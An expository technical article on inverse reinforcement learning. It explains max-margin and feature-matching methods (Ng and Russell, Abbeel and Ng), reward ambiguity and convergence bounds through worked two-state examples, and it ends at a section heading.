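# Maximum margin and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: formulations, identifiability and computational cost

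## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour and a model of its environment. A reward function gives each situation a numerical score. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

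People can often do a task well without being able to specify what doing it well means. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but were not confident that they could weight these factors, and they note that engineers tend to tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. IRL would instead infer the weights from how people drive. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, also propose using IRL in science to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

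Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and two early families of methods handle this ambiguity differently. Maximum margin methods pick the reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the largest margin, while Bayesian methods compute a probability distribution over rewards.

### Rewards, policies and values

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), by far the most popular framework according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. A reward one step away is worth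 γ times the same reward now, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

R assigns a number to each state. Some papers assign rewards to actions or transitions instead. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses only state rewards because IRL data typically contain little information about the worth of individual actions, and a richer reward function would make overfitting more likely.

A policy π is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π for ever. For a policy that picks one action per state, the value satisfies the Bellman equation:

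V^π(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′)

In words, a state is worth the reward there plus the discounted worth of wherever the policy leads next. There is one such equation per state and all of them are linear, so matrix algebra solves them together:

V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

Here R and V^π are lists with one entry per state, I is the identity matrix, and T^π is the table of transition probabilities under π. For a fixed policy, each value is therefore a sum of the rewards, weighted by discounted counts of the agent's visits to each state.

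The Q-value covers a single departure from the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V^π(s′)

The agent takes action a once and then goes back to following π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, and V* and Q* stand for the values under an optimal policy. They obey

V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a)

which says that an optimal agent gets the value of the best action open to it. There is also a test for optimality: π is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it takes has the highest Q^π-value. If no one-step departure helps, no longer plan of departures helps either. IRL leans on this test heavily, because it turns the claim "this agent behaves optimally" into a list of inequalities that the unknown reward has to satisfy.

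### A two-state example

The smallest interesting case has two states, 1 and 2. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state, and its moves always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5, and the states have rewards r1 and r2, each between −1 and 1. The demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour the learner watches (called the "expert" in many papers), moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays in state 2.

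Under that policy an agent in state 2 stays there, so V(2) = r2 + 0.5·V(2), which gives V(2) = 2·r2. An agent in state 1 collects r1 once and then moves to state 2, so V(1) = r1 + 0.5·2·r2 = r1 + r2. An agent starting from state 1 visits that state once, and its discounted visits to state 2 also total one.

For which rewards is this policy optimal? From either state s, going to state 2 has the Q-value r_s + 0.5·V(2) = r_s + r2. Going to state 1 once and then resuming the policy has the Q-value r_s + 0.5·V(1) = r_s + (r1 + r2)/2. The first exceeds the second by

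(r2 − r1)/2

and the policy passes the test whenever r2 is at least r1. In that case the values just computed are the optimal ones, V*(2) = 2·r2 and V*(1) = r1 + r2. When r1 is the larger, the roles swap: V*(1) = 2·r1 and V*(2) = r1 + r2. The difference between the two Q*-values is still (r2 − r1)/2, now negative.

### Russell's question and its forerunners

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. In his wording, which Ramachandran and Amir adopt, the learner has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. From these, the learner has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

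The problem is simpler when stated in terms of an MDP. In the standard set-up, the agent observes its state, so its sensory inputs need no separate record. The model of the environment is everything in the MDP except R. The behaviour is either the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, each a list of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that "best explains" these data, and methods differ mainly in how they define "best". An important difference from Russell's version is that the basic formulation has a single environment rather than a "variety of circumstances".

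Control engineers had asked a similar question more than thirty years earlier. Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* concerns systems whose state responds linearly to the controls, with a cost that is quadratic in the state and the controls. (A cost is a reward with its sign flipped.) For such systems, the best controller multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix, called the feedback gain. The inverse problem is to find which quadratic cost makes a given gain optimal. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) credits Kalman with proposing the field and describes earlier work in which the gain is known exactly. Its own method uses noisy observations of the system's path or of the controls. Research on the problem continues, including *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025).

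The distinction between "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" has since become less clear. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) use both terms for learning the hidden objective behind a demonstration. But Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control" for learning the demonstrator's mapping from states to actions.

Economists have their own version of this problem in structural estimation, which fits the preference parameters of a decision-making model to people's actual choices. Ramachandran and Amir mention this connection only briefly. Revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they choose, is closer in spirit to IRL. The main difference, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), is that work on eliciting preferences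 typically looks at single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences of them, where an action may be attractive only for what it leads to later.

Operations researchers also arrived at this problem through inverse optimization, in which they start with decisions and look for an objective that makes them optimal. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) describe an inverse optimization method for MDPs that Erkin and colleagues published in 2010, and remark that the two literatures developed in parallel with little exchange.

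### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

If every state has the same reward c, the agent collects c at every step whatever it does, for a total discounted reward of c/(1 − γ). Every policy is therefore optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell pointed out the special case of zero reward everywhere, which is a formally correct but useless answer to Russell's question.

Throwing out constant rewards does not help much. Take any reward R, multiply it by a positive number k and add a constant c. Since values are weighted sums of rewards, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the value of every policy changes from V^π(s) to k·V^π(s) + c/(1 − γ). This leaves the ranking of policies as it was. No amount of watching an optimal agent in this environment could reveal k or c. (If rewards may depend on transitions, a further kind of change called potential shaping also leaves optimal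 policies alone.)

The ambiguity goes beyond the reward's scale and offset. Ramachandran and Amir describe an MDP with four states in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one of them, s1. Its preferred action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator might find s1 itself rewarding, or it might go there only to reach s2, or only to reach s3. All three explanations are sensible, and none is a rescaled copy of another.

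The two-state example shows both kinds of ambiguity. Each row below gives a reward under which always going to state 2 is optimal, and the last column shows how much better that move is than the other, (r2 − r1)/2.

| r1 | r2 | V*(1) | V*(2) | Lead of "go to 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
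| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is the first halved, and the third is the first with 0.5 subtracted from both rewards. In the fourth row, the demonstrator has only a slight preference between the states. In the fifth, it dislikes both and chooses the one it dislikes less. In the last, it is indifferent, so its choice of state 2 is arbitrary. If r1 and r2 are the coordinates of a point in a square, perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy rules out half of the square but doesn't distinguish between points in the other half.

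### Learning the reward and learning the policy

How much this matters depends on the learner's purpose. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks. In reward learning, the aim is to infer the reward itself, as when a psychologist models how animals learn or a poker program estimates what its opponent values. Apprenticeship learning uses the reward as a means of acting as well as the demonstrator.

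For the second task, the ambiguity can be harmless. If the demonstrator was optimal, going to state 2 is right whatever the true pair is, and any pair with r2 above r1 leads an agent there. Abbeel and Ng build their method on this. They prove that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's unknown reward, but they state that it may never recover that reward. Such a proof does not show that a method can identify what the demonstrator wants.

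The two aims also require different measures of success, and Arora and Doshi discuss several. The distance between the learned reward and the true one is a poor guide to behaviour, because a learner that settles on (0, 0.1) when the true reward is (−1, 1) gets both numbers badly wrong but still produces a perfect policy. Counting the states in which the learned policy agrees with the demonstrator's is also unreliable, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the values of the two policies under the true reward. This works only in tests where the experimenter knows the true reward, and it measures apprenticeship rather than reward learning.

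If the goal is a policy, one could copy the demonstrator's actions directly, which Osa and colleagues discuss under the name of behavioural cloning. The usual reason for inferring a reward instead, which Arora and Doshi trace to Russell, is that a reward transfers to new environments. Even a small change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a copied policy useless, but the agent can plan again from the same reward.

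The argument is sound if the learner has the right reward, but the ambiguity makes that doubtful. For example, we can add a corridor to the two-state example, as a third state with a known reward of 0 that the agent must pass through on its way from state 1 to state 2. Staying in state 1 is still worth 2·r1, but leaving is now worth r1 + 0.5·r2, because the rewards of state 2 arrive one step later. Under the pair (0, 1), the agent should leave, because leaving is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0. Under (0.9, 1), it should stay, because staying is worth 1.8 and leaving is worth 1.4. Both pairs fit the original demonstrations perfectly, but they lead to opposite choices in the new environment. Watching the demonstrator in the corridor version too would have distinguished them, and Russell's "variety of circumstances" was presumably meant to provide this kind of evidence.

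The original demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, so each method has to add a criterion or assumption. A maximum margin method takes the reward under which the demonstrated action has the largest lead. In the example, the lead (r2 − r1)/2 is largest at r1 = −1 and r2 = 1, where it equals 1. This maximum exists only because the rewards are bounded; without limits, doubling a reward would double its lead. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, the probability of each reward before any data, and reweights every pair (r1, r2) by how probable it makes the observed moves. The result is the posterior, in which (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) can all keep some weight. In the corridor, the maximum margin reward favours leaving state 1, whereas the posterior puts some weight on leaving and some on staying, in proportions that depend on the prior and on how reliable the learner takes the demonstrator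 to be.

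## Which rewards make a policy optimal, and a linear program for choosing one

In the two-state example, the rewards that explain the demonstrator's behaviour are those with r2 ≥ r1. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derive the equivalent condition for any MDP with finitely many states and build a maximum margin method on it. Their basic version assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, and that all of those actions are optimal.

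### The optimality condition

By the one-step test for optimality, the demonstrator's action π(s) must have, in every state s, a Q-value at least as high as that of any alternative action a:

R(s) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V^π(s′)

The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so that term cancels. Dividing by γ (assuming it isn't zero) leaves

Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V^π(s′)

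In words, the demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one that a leads to. Let T^a be the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The inequalities for all the states then stack into T^π V^π ≥ T^a V^π, row by row. Since V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R, substitution gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(T^π − T^a)(I − γT^π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

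The learner already has the model and the demonstrator's policy, which determine everything to the left of R. The condition is therefore a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, with one inequality for each state and alternative action. An MDP with ten states and four actions has more than a million policies that pick one action per state, but checking 30 inequalities is enough to show that none of them is better than the demonstrator's.

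In the two-state example, the rows of (I − γT^π)⁻¹ are (1, 1) and (0, 2). Each row gives the agent's discounted visit counts from one starting state. Both rows of T^π − T^a are (−1, 1), because the demonstrator's action leads to state 2 and the alternative leads to state 1. The product (T^π − T^a)(I − γT^π)⁻¹ also has (−1, 1) in both rows, so the condition is r2 − r1 ≥ 0 in each state.

If all the inequalities hold strictly, π is the only optimal policy. If one holds with equality, another action is just as good in that state, so the demonstrator's choice between them was arbitrary.

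### The shape of the feasible reward set

The rewards that satisfy the condition make up the feasible reward set. If R is in the set, so is any positive multiple of R, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number leaves it true. If R and R′ are both in the set, so is their sum. The set is therefore a convex cone, and the average of any two rewards that explain the behaviour also explains it. For example, (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 1) average to (0.2, 0.75), which also favours state 2.

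Constant rewards make every policy optimal, so they are always in the cone. They satisfy every inequality with equality, whether the constant is positive or negative, and so form a line of useless solutions. In the two-state example, the cone is the half-plane r2 ≥ r1, and the constant rewards are its boundary, r2 = r1.

Limiting each reward to the range from −1 to 1 cuts this half-plane down to a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The first two corners are constant rewards. At the third, the demonstrator's preference for state 2 is as strong as the limits allow.

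### The linear program

Ng and Russell add two preferences to choose a reward from the feasible set. They want the demonstrator's action to beat the best alternative by as much as possible, summed over all states, and they want the rewards to be small. Writing T^π(s) for the row of T^π that belongs to state s, the problem is to maximise

Σ_s min_{a ≠ π(s)} [(T^π(s) − T^a(s))(I − γT^π)⁻¹ R] − λ · Σ_s |R(s)|

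subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. The minimum picks out the gap to the best alternative, since the best alternative is the one that the demonstrator's action beats by least. The gap is the lead in Q-values divided by γ, which cancelled in the derivation. In the example it is r2 − r1 instead of (r2 − r1)/2. The second sum is the L1 norm of the reward, and the penalty λ sets its weight against the margin. R_max stops the margin from growing without limit.

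This problem contains minimums and absolute values, which are not linear, so it has to be rewritten as a linear program. The standard method is to add a variable for each state and require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps. Maximising the sum of these variables raises each one to its state's smallest gap. The absolute values can be removed in a similar way.

For the two-state example, the objective is

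2(r2 − r1) − λ(|r1| + |r2|)

Raising r2 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the margin term and λ to the penalty. Lowering r1 from 0 to −1 does the same. If λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective and the solution is (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, both decrease it and the solution is (0, 0). If λ is exactly 2, every feasible pair with r1 ≤ 0 ≤ r2 is optimal.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that a large enough λ always makes the zero reward optimal, and they give a formula for a sufficient value, which is 2 in the two-state example. Doubling R_max would change the solution to (−2, 2) but would not change the threshold.

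The example is too symmetrical to show why anyone would want the penalty, but a third state is enough. Suppose that the agent can go from any of three states to any other or stay, that the discount factor is still 0.5, and that the demonstrator always goes to state 2. The gap in each state is then r2 minus the larger of r1 and r3. Widening the gap by raising r2 takes a change to one reward, whereas widening it from below takes a change to two, r1 and r3 together. The objective is 3(r2 − max(r1, r3)) − λ(|r1| + |r2| + |r3|), and its solutions are:

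| λ | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a single non-zero reward explains everything the demonstrator does, which is the kind of answer Ng and Russell wanted. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, 2012), the suggested λ is just below the value at which the whole reward becomes zero, since this gives the simplest reward that still explains something. Zhu and colleagues automate the search for this threshold by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

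### What the program costs and what it needs

Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, and this program is small. For m states and k actions, Zhu and colleagues count 2mk inequalities, including the limits on the rewards. The learner must also invert one m-by-m matrix, which takes on the order of m³ steps with standard methods. It doesn't have to solve the MDP for an optimal policy, because the demonstrator has already supplied one.

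Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16×16 grid in which the agent could move in four directions or stay, with a 10% chance of a random move. The problem has 256 states and five actions, so 2,560 inequalities. It took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor, whereas Zhu and colleagues say that other IRL algorithms generally need minutes at this scale. They also value the program for its reproducibility. Most IRL formulations are non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum that depends on where it started. Every local optimum of a convex problem is a global one. Zhu and colleagues have psychologists and neuroscientists in mind, who may base further experiments on an inferred reward. (Convexity doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as the tie at λ = 2 shows.)

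The linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be enormous. Twenty on-off variables give over a million states, and a table of transition probabilities between a million states has a trillion entries for each action. The program also requires the demonstrator's action in every state, including states the demonstrator never visits.

If the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal fails, the learner may recover no useful reward. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example always stays where it is. Staying in state 1 is optimal only if r1 ≥ r2, and staying in state 2 is optimal only if r2 ≥ r1, so only constant rewards satisfy both, and any positive λ then reduces them to (0, 0). The demonstrator may stay because moving takes effort, but a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent that.

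Zhu and colleagues warn of the same outcome for an agent that pursues several goals in turn, because its actions at different times contradict one another. They propose splitting the record into segments with one goal each and solving a separate program for each segment, with the optimality condition imposed only on the states visited in it. The learner then needs another method to find where the goal changes.

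### Linear features for large state spaces

For large or infinite state spaces, Ng and Russell give up the table of rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R(s) = α1·φ1(s) + α2·φ2(s) + … + αd·φd(s)

A feature φi might be a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. The learner has to find only the d weights, however many states there are. Values are weighted sums of rewards, so they break up in the same way. If V_i^π is the value of the demonstrator's policy when φi alone is the reward, then

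V^π = α1·V_1^π + … + αd·V_d^π

A subroutine estimates each V_i^π once, without any matrix inversion, and the optimality condition is again linear, this time in the weights.

There is still one inequality for each state and alternative action, so there may be infinitely many. Ng and Russell therefore impose them only on a large but finite sample of states. A more serious problem is that the features may be too crude to express any nonzero reward under which the demonstrator is optimal, in which case enforcing every inequality would leave zero as the only solution.

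To avoid this, Ng and Russell allow violations but charge for them. They pass each gap x through the function

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and 2x if x < 0

and maximise the sum over the sampled states of the smallest p(x), with every weight between −1 and 1. Because p(x) is simply the smaller of x and 2x, the problem remains a linear program. The factor 2, Fischer notes, is a heuristic choice. It means that a violation of 0.1 in one state costs 0.2, and is worth accepting if it widens the gaps elsewhere by more than 0.2 in total. The solution can therefore be a reward under which the demonstrator makes mistakes, even when the features could have expressed a non-zero reward under which it makes none. The tabular program rules this out.

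### Learning from sampled trajectories

The learner usually has a finite set of trajectories and no complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm keeps the features and replaces one-step departures with a growing list of rival policies, all starting from the same state s0. (If the starting state varies, a dummy state placed before it takes care of this.) It runs as follows:

1. For each feature, add up its discounted values along each of the demonstrator's trajectories, and average these totals over the trajectories. Start the list of rivals with a random policy.
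2. Simulate each rival from s0 and compute the same averages for it.
3. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the sum of p(V̂(demonstrator) − V̂(rival)) over all the rivals, where V̂ is the estimated value from s0. This is a linear program in the weights.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

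The new rival policy is the one that scores highest under the current reward estimate. If it scores higher than the demonstrator, the estimate must be wrong (sampling error aside), and including the rival in the next linear program can change the weights.

In the two-state example, suppose each state is its own feature, the agent starts in state 1, and the first rival policy always stays there. The demonstrator's discounted visits are 1 to each state, and the rival's are 2 to state 1 and 0 to state 2. The difference in value is (r1 + r2) − 2·r1 = r2 − r1, which is largest at (r1, r2) = (−1, 1). The demonstrator's policy is the best one for that reward, so one round is enough.

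Larger problems can take many rounds, and each round requires solving an MDP and running new simulations. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. The procedure also has no natural end point. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* stops it after a large number of iterations, while Fischer continues until the reward is satisfactory.

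### How the algorithms did in tests

Ng and Russell demonstrated their algorithms on small problems with known rewards. One was a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from square to square, with a reward in a single square. According to The Gradient, raising λ made the recovered reward simpler. The gridworld was an easy test for the L1 penalty, which favours rewards with few non-zero entries, because the true reward had only one.

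Their continuous problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. Fischer reports that after a few iterations the recovered reward was very close to the true one and described the behaviour well.

In later tests on their 16×16 grid, Zhu and colleagues gave the tabular program the complete optimal policy and set λ to 2 and R_max to 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional. (Adding a constant to either reward changes this measure but not behaviour.) The best policy under the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94% of states. The constraints make the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state, so the mismatches are probably ties, where another action is equally good and a planner may choose it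 instead.

O’Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a variant of the trajectory algorithm on 5×5 grids. The squares fell into three, four or five groups, and all squares in a group had the same reward. The data were 10, 50 or 100 trajectories of ten steps each, with 20 trials for each amount. O'Briant's variant adds up the differences in discounted visits over all rounds so far, and then maximises their product with the rewards, minus an L1 penalty of 1.2. In that problem, each reward can be set separately from the others, so its best value is always −1, 0 or 1. The variant cannot return anything in between. (O'Briant's argument does not carry over to the tabular program, where the inequalities tie the rewards of different states together.)

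On the grid with five groups, the true rewards were 1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33 and −1, and the variant typically returned 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. This keeps the extremes but loses the difference between a mildly good square and a neutral one.

It did worse on the grid with three groups when the noise was "wind", which replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one 30% of the time. The true rewards were 1, 0.95 and −1. Averaged over the trials, the estimate of the 0.95 reward was 0.05 with 10 trajectories, 0.55 with 50 and 0.10 with 100, so it did not steadily improve with more data. O'Briant also tried noise from random changes in how much the agent liked each action, and the average with 100 trajectories was then 0.95. That average combines about nineteen estimates of 1 with an occasional 0, so no single trial can have produced 0.95.

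### What justifies the margin

The optimality condition is a theorem, but Ng and Russell describe their criteria for choosing among rewards, including the preference for a large margin, as "natural heuristics". The Gradient reports that they expected other useful criteria to exist.

A large margin can help if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's policy, because planning algorithms often compute Q-values only approximately. The planner still picks the demonstrator's action if every error is smaller than half that action's lead in Q-value. Under (−1, 1), the lead is 1, so errors below 0.5 don't change the choice. Under (0.9, 1), the lead is only 0.05, and an error of 0.03 in each Q-value could reverse it.

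The margin is much less justified as a way to infer what the demonstrator wants, because an optimal agent's choices don't show how large the margin is. When λ is below 2, the program returns (−1, 1) even if the demonstrator's rewards are (0.9, 1). In the corridor version of the example, the returned rewards wrongly send the agent away from state 1.

The limits on the reward also affect the solution. Zhu and colleagues mention that a user who knows the rewards are non-negative can set the lower limit to 0. In the two-state example, this changes the solution from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), so a demonstrator who seemed to dislike state 1 now seems indifferent to it. Both solutions lead to the same choices in the original environment. But if the agent could also stay in a third state with a known reward of −0.5, it would prefer that state to state 1 under (−1, 1) but not under (0, 1).

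More troublingly, the solution depends on which actions the user lists. Suppose that each state in the example has a third action, which leads to state 2 with probability 0.99 and to state 1 with probability 0.01. The demonstrator still goes to state 2 for certain, its preferences have not changed, and the feasible set is still r2 ≥ r1. But the best alternative is now almost as good as the demonstrator's action, so the gap in each state falls from r2 − r1 to a hundredth of that, and the threshold for λ falls from 2 to 0.02. With λ = 1, the program now returns (0, 0) instead of (−1, 1). An exact duplicate of the demonstrator's action would reduce the gap to zero, and any positive λ would then give the zero reward.

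A user can delete exact duplicates and retune λ, but needs some idea of what a sensible reward looks like to know when to stop tuning. Later Bayesian work recasts the linear program as a search for the most probable reward under a particular prior and model of the demonstrator. This at least expresses the choice of margin as assumptions that people can state and dispute.

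## Apprenticeship learning by margins between feature expectations

Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm has no stopping rule and no guarantee about the policies it finds. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng added both by trying to match the demonstrator's performance instead of recovering its reward. Like the earlier algorithm, theirs repeatedly estimates a reward, computes a policy for it and adds that policy to a list. It stops when a mixture of the listed policies behaves enough like the demonstrator to have nearly the same value under every reward the demonstrator might have.

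### Why matching feature expectations is enough

The reward is again a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so every reward lies between −1 and 1.

The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent following π can expect:

μ(π) = E[φ(s0) + γ·φ(s1) + γ²·φ(s2) + …]

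This is a list of k numbers. If one feature marks whether a car is in the right lane, its entry in μ is the expected discounted time in that lane. As in Ng and Russell's version with features, the value of the policy from its starting state is a weighted sum of these entries:

V(π) = w·μ(π)

Feature expectations depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The learner can therefore estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over trajectories, without knowing the demonstrator's reward.

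Suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations are within a Euclidean distance ε of μ_E. Then for every admissible w,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because ‖w‖₂ is never greater than the sum of the absolute entries of w, which is at most 1. The two policies therefore differ in value by at most ε under every admissible reward, including the true one. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy loss is at most ε. If it isn't, the learner still performs about as well as the demonstrator, but the policy loss also includes the demonstrator's own loss. If the features only approximate the true reward, the guarantee loosens by an amount proportional to the largest approximation error in any state.

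### The loop and the final mixture

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Estimate μ_E from the trajectories. Pick any policy as the first rival and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the largest margin t for which w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t holds for every rival j.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Plan an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), compute its feature expectations, add it to the rivals and return to step 2.

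The margin t in step 2 is the smallest difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and any competing policy, whereas Ng and Russell sum the differences over all competing policies. The demonstrator's value must exceed every competing policy's by at least the same t, however similar their behaviour is. Maximum margin planning later scaled the margin by a measure of how much the behaviours differ. The limit on the length of w is quadratic, so step 2 is a quadratic program rather than a linear one.

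A support vector machine, a standard classification method, can solve this problem with μ_E as its only positive example and the rivals' feature expectations as its negative ones. If we treat these feature expectations as points in k-dimensional space, w is perpendicular to the hyperplane that separates μ_E from the rivals with the widest gap. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest weighted average of the rivals' points.

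When the loop stops, at least one rival is within ε of the demonstrator's value or better, but which one may depend on the unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer look through the policies and choose an acceptable one. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the weighted average of the rivals' feature expectations that is closest to μ_E. The agent then uses the weights as probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each run, and follows it throughout. The feature expectations of this mixture equal the weighted average exactly. The mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

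### The two-state example

With one feature per state and a start in state 1, the demonstrator's feature expectations are its discounted visits to each state, (1, 1). A first rival policy that always goes to state 1 has feature expectations (2, 0). Ng and Russell's limits on each weight gave w = (−1, 1) in this example, while the limit on the length of w gives (−1, 1)/√2, with a margin of √2. The next policy is again the demonstrator's own, so the margin falls to zero and the loop stops with a policy that matches the demonstrator's value under every pair (r1, r2).

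The algorithm has not identified which pair is the true one. Its weights came from a comparison with a single, arbitrary rival. On the last pass, any w of length at most 1 that gives state 2 at least as much weight as state 1 attains the best margin, which is zero. These w again form the feasible reward set, which includes constant rewards. Abbeel and Ng stress that the guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, not on recovering the reward. It also applies only to the environment in which the learner matched them.

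The mixture is needed when no single rival matches the demonstrator. Suppose a less competent demonstrator tosses a coin at the start and then either always goes to state 1 or always goes to state 2, so that μ_E = (1.5, 0.5). With the same first rival, w is again (−1, 1)/√2, and the margin is about 0.71. The second rival always goes to state 2. μ_E is now halfway between the two rivals' feature expectations, so the loop stops, and the mixture gives each rival a probability of one half. But if the true reward is (0, 1), the mixture is worth only 0.5, the same as the demonstrator, while always going to state 2 is worth 1.

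### How many rounds the loop needs

Abbeel and Ng also describe a projection method, which replaces the quadratic program in step 2 with a short calculation. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets w = μ_E − μ̄. After planning for this reward, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to μ′, the new policy's feature expectations.

A geometric argument limits the number of rounds. Each entry of μ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies' points are further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). Let d be the distance from μ̄ to μ_E. Since μ′ belongs to the best policy for the reward μ_E − μ̄, it lies at least as far in that direction as μ_E does. It may be off to one side, but by no more than D. Trigonometry then gives

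new distance ≤ d · D/√(D² + d²)

From an inequality of this form, Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The number of features and the discount factor enter through D, the size of the space that the search has to cover. The error ε enters because progress slows down near the target: at distance ε, a round is only sure to remove a fraction of about ε²/(2D²) of what remains. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first factor by 100 for a fixed ε. Values can also grow tenfold, however, so the bound does not change if the learner tolerates the same relative error.

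The logarithm is unnecessary. Squaring and inverting the inequality shows that 1/d² grows by at least 1/D² in every round, so after n rounds d is at most D/√n, and k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds are enough. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, obtained this improvement by recognising that the projection method is a case of the 1956 Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a convex function over a convex set using only a subroutine that finds the best point under a linear objective. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, the set contains the feature expectations of all mixtures, and the subroutine is ordinary planning. The set can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, |A|^|S|, but each round computes only one.

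The link to Frank–Wolfe also led to a faster method. Standard rounds can only add policies to the mixture, so a bad early choice loses weight slowly. Zahavy and colleagues use "away steps", which take probability directly from a policy that moves the mixture in the wrong direction. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². But the rate also depends on the set's facial distance, a quantity determined by its shape, and they leave open how to bound this from the properties of the MDP. Away steps had a clear advantage in their tests on a 5×5 grid and a simulated highway.

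In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) say that the max-margin version already has a similar advantage. They identify it with a variant of Frank–Wolfe that in every round chooses the best mixture of all the policies found so far, and that also converges geometrically. They add that Abbeel and Ng had seen this version converge faster in practice, but Abbeel and Ng report that the projection method did slightly better.

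### How many trajectories the learner needs

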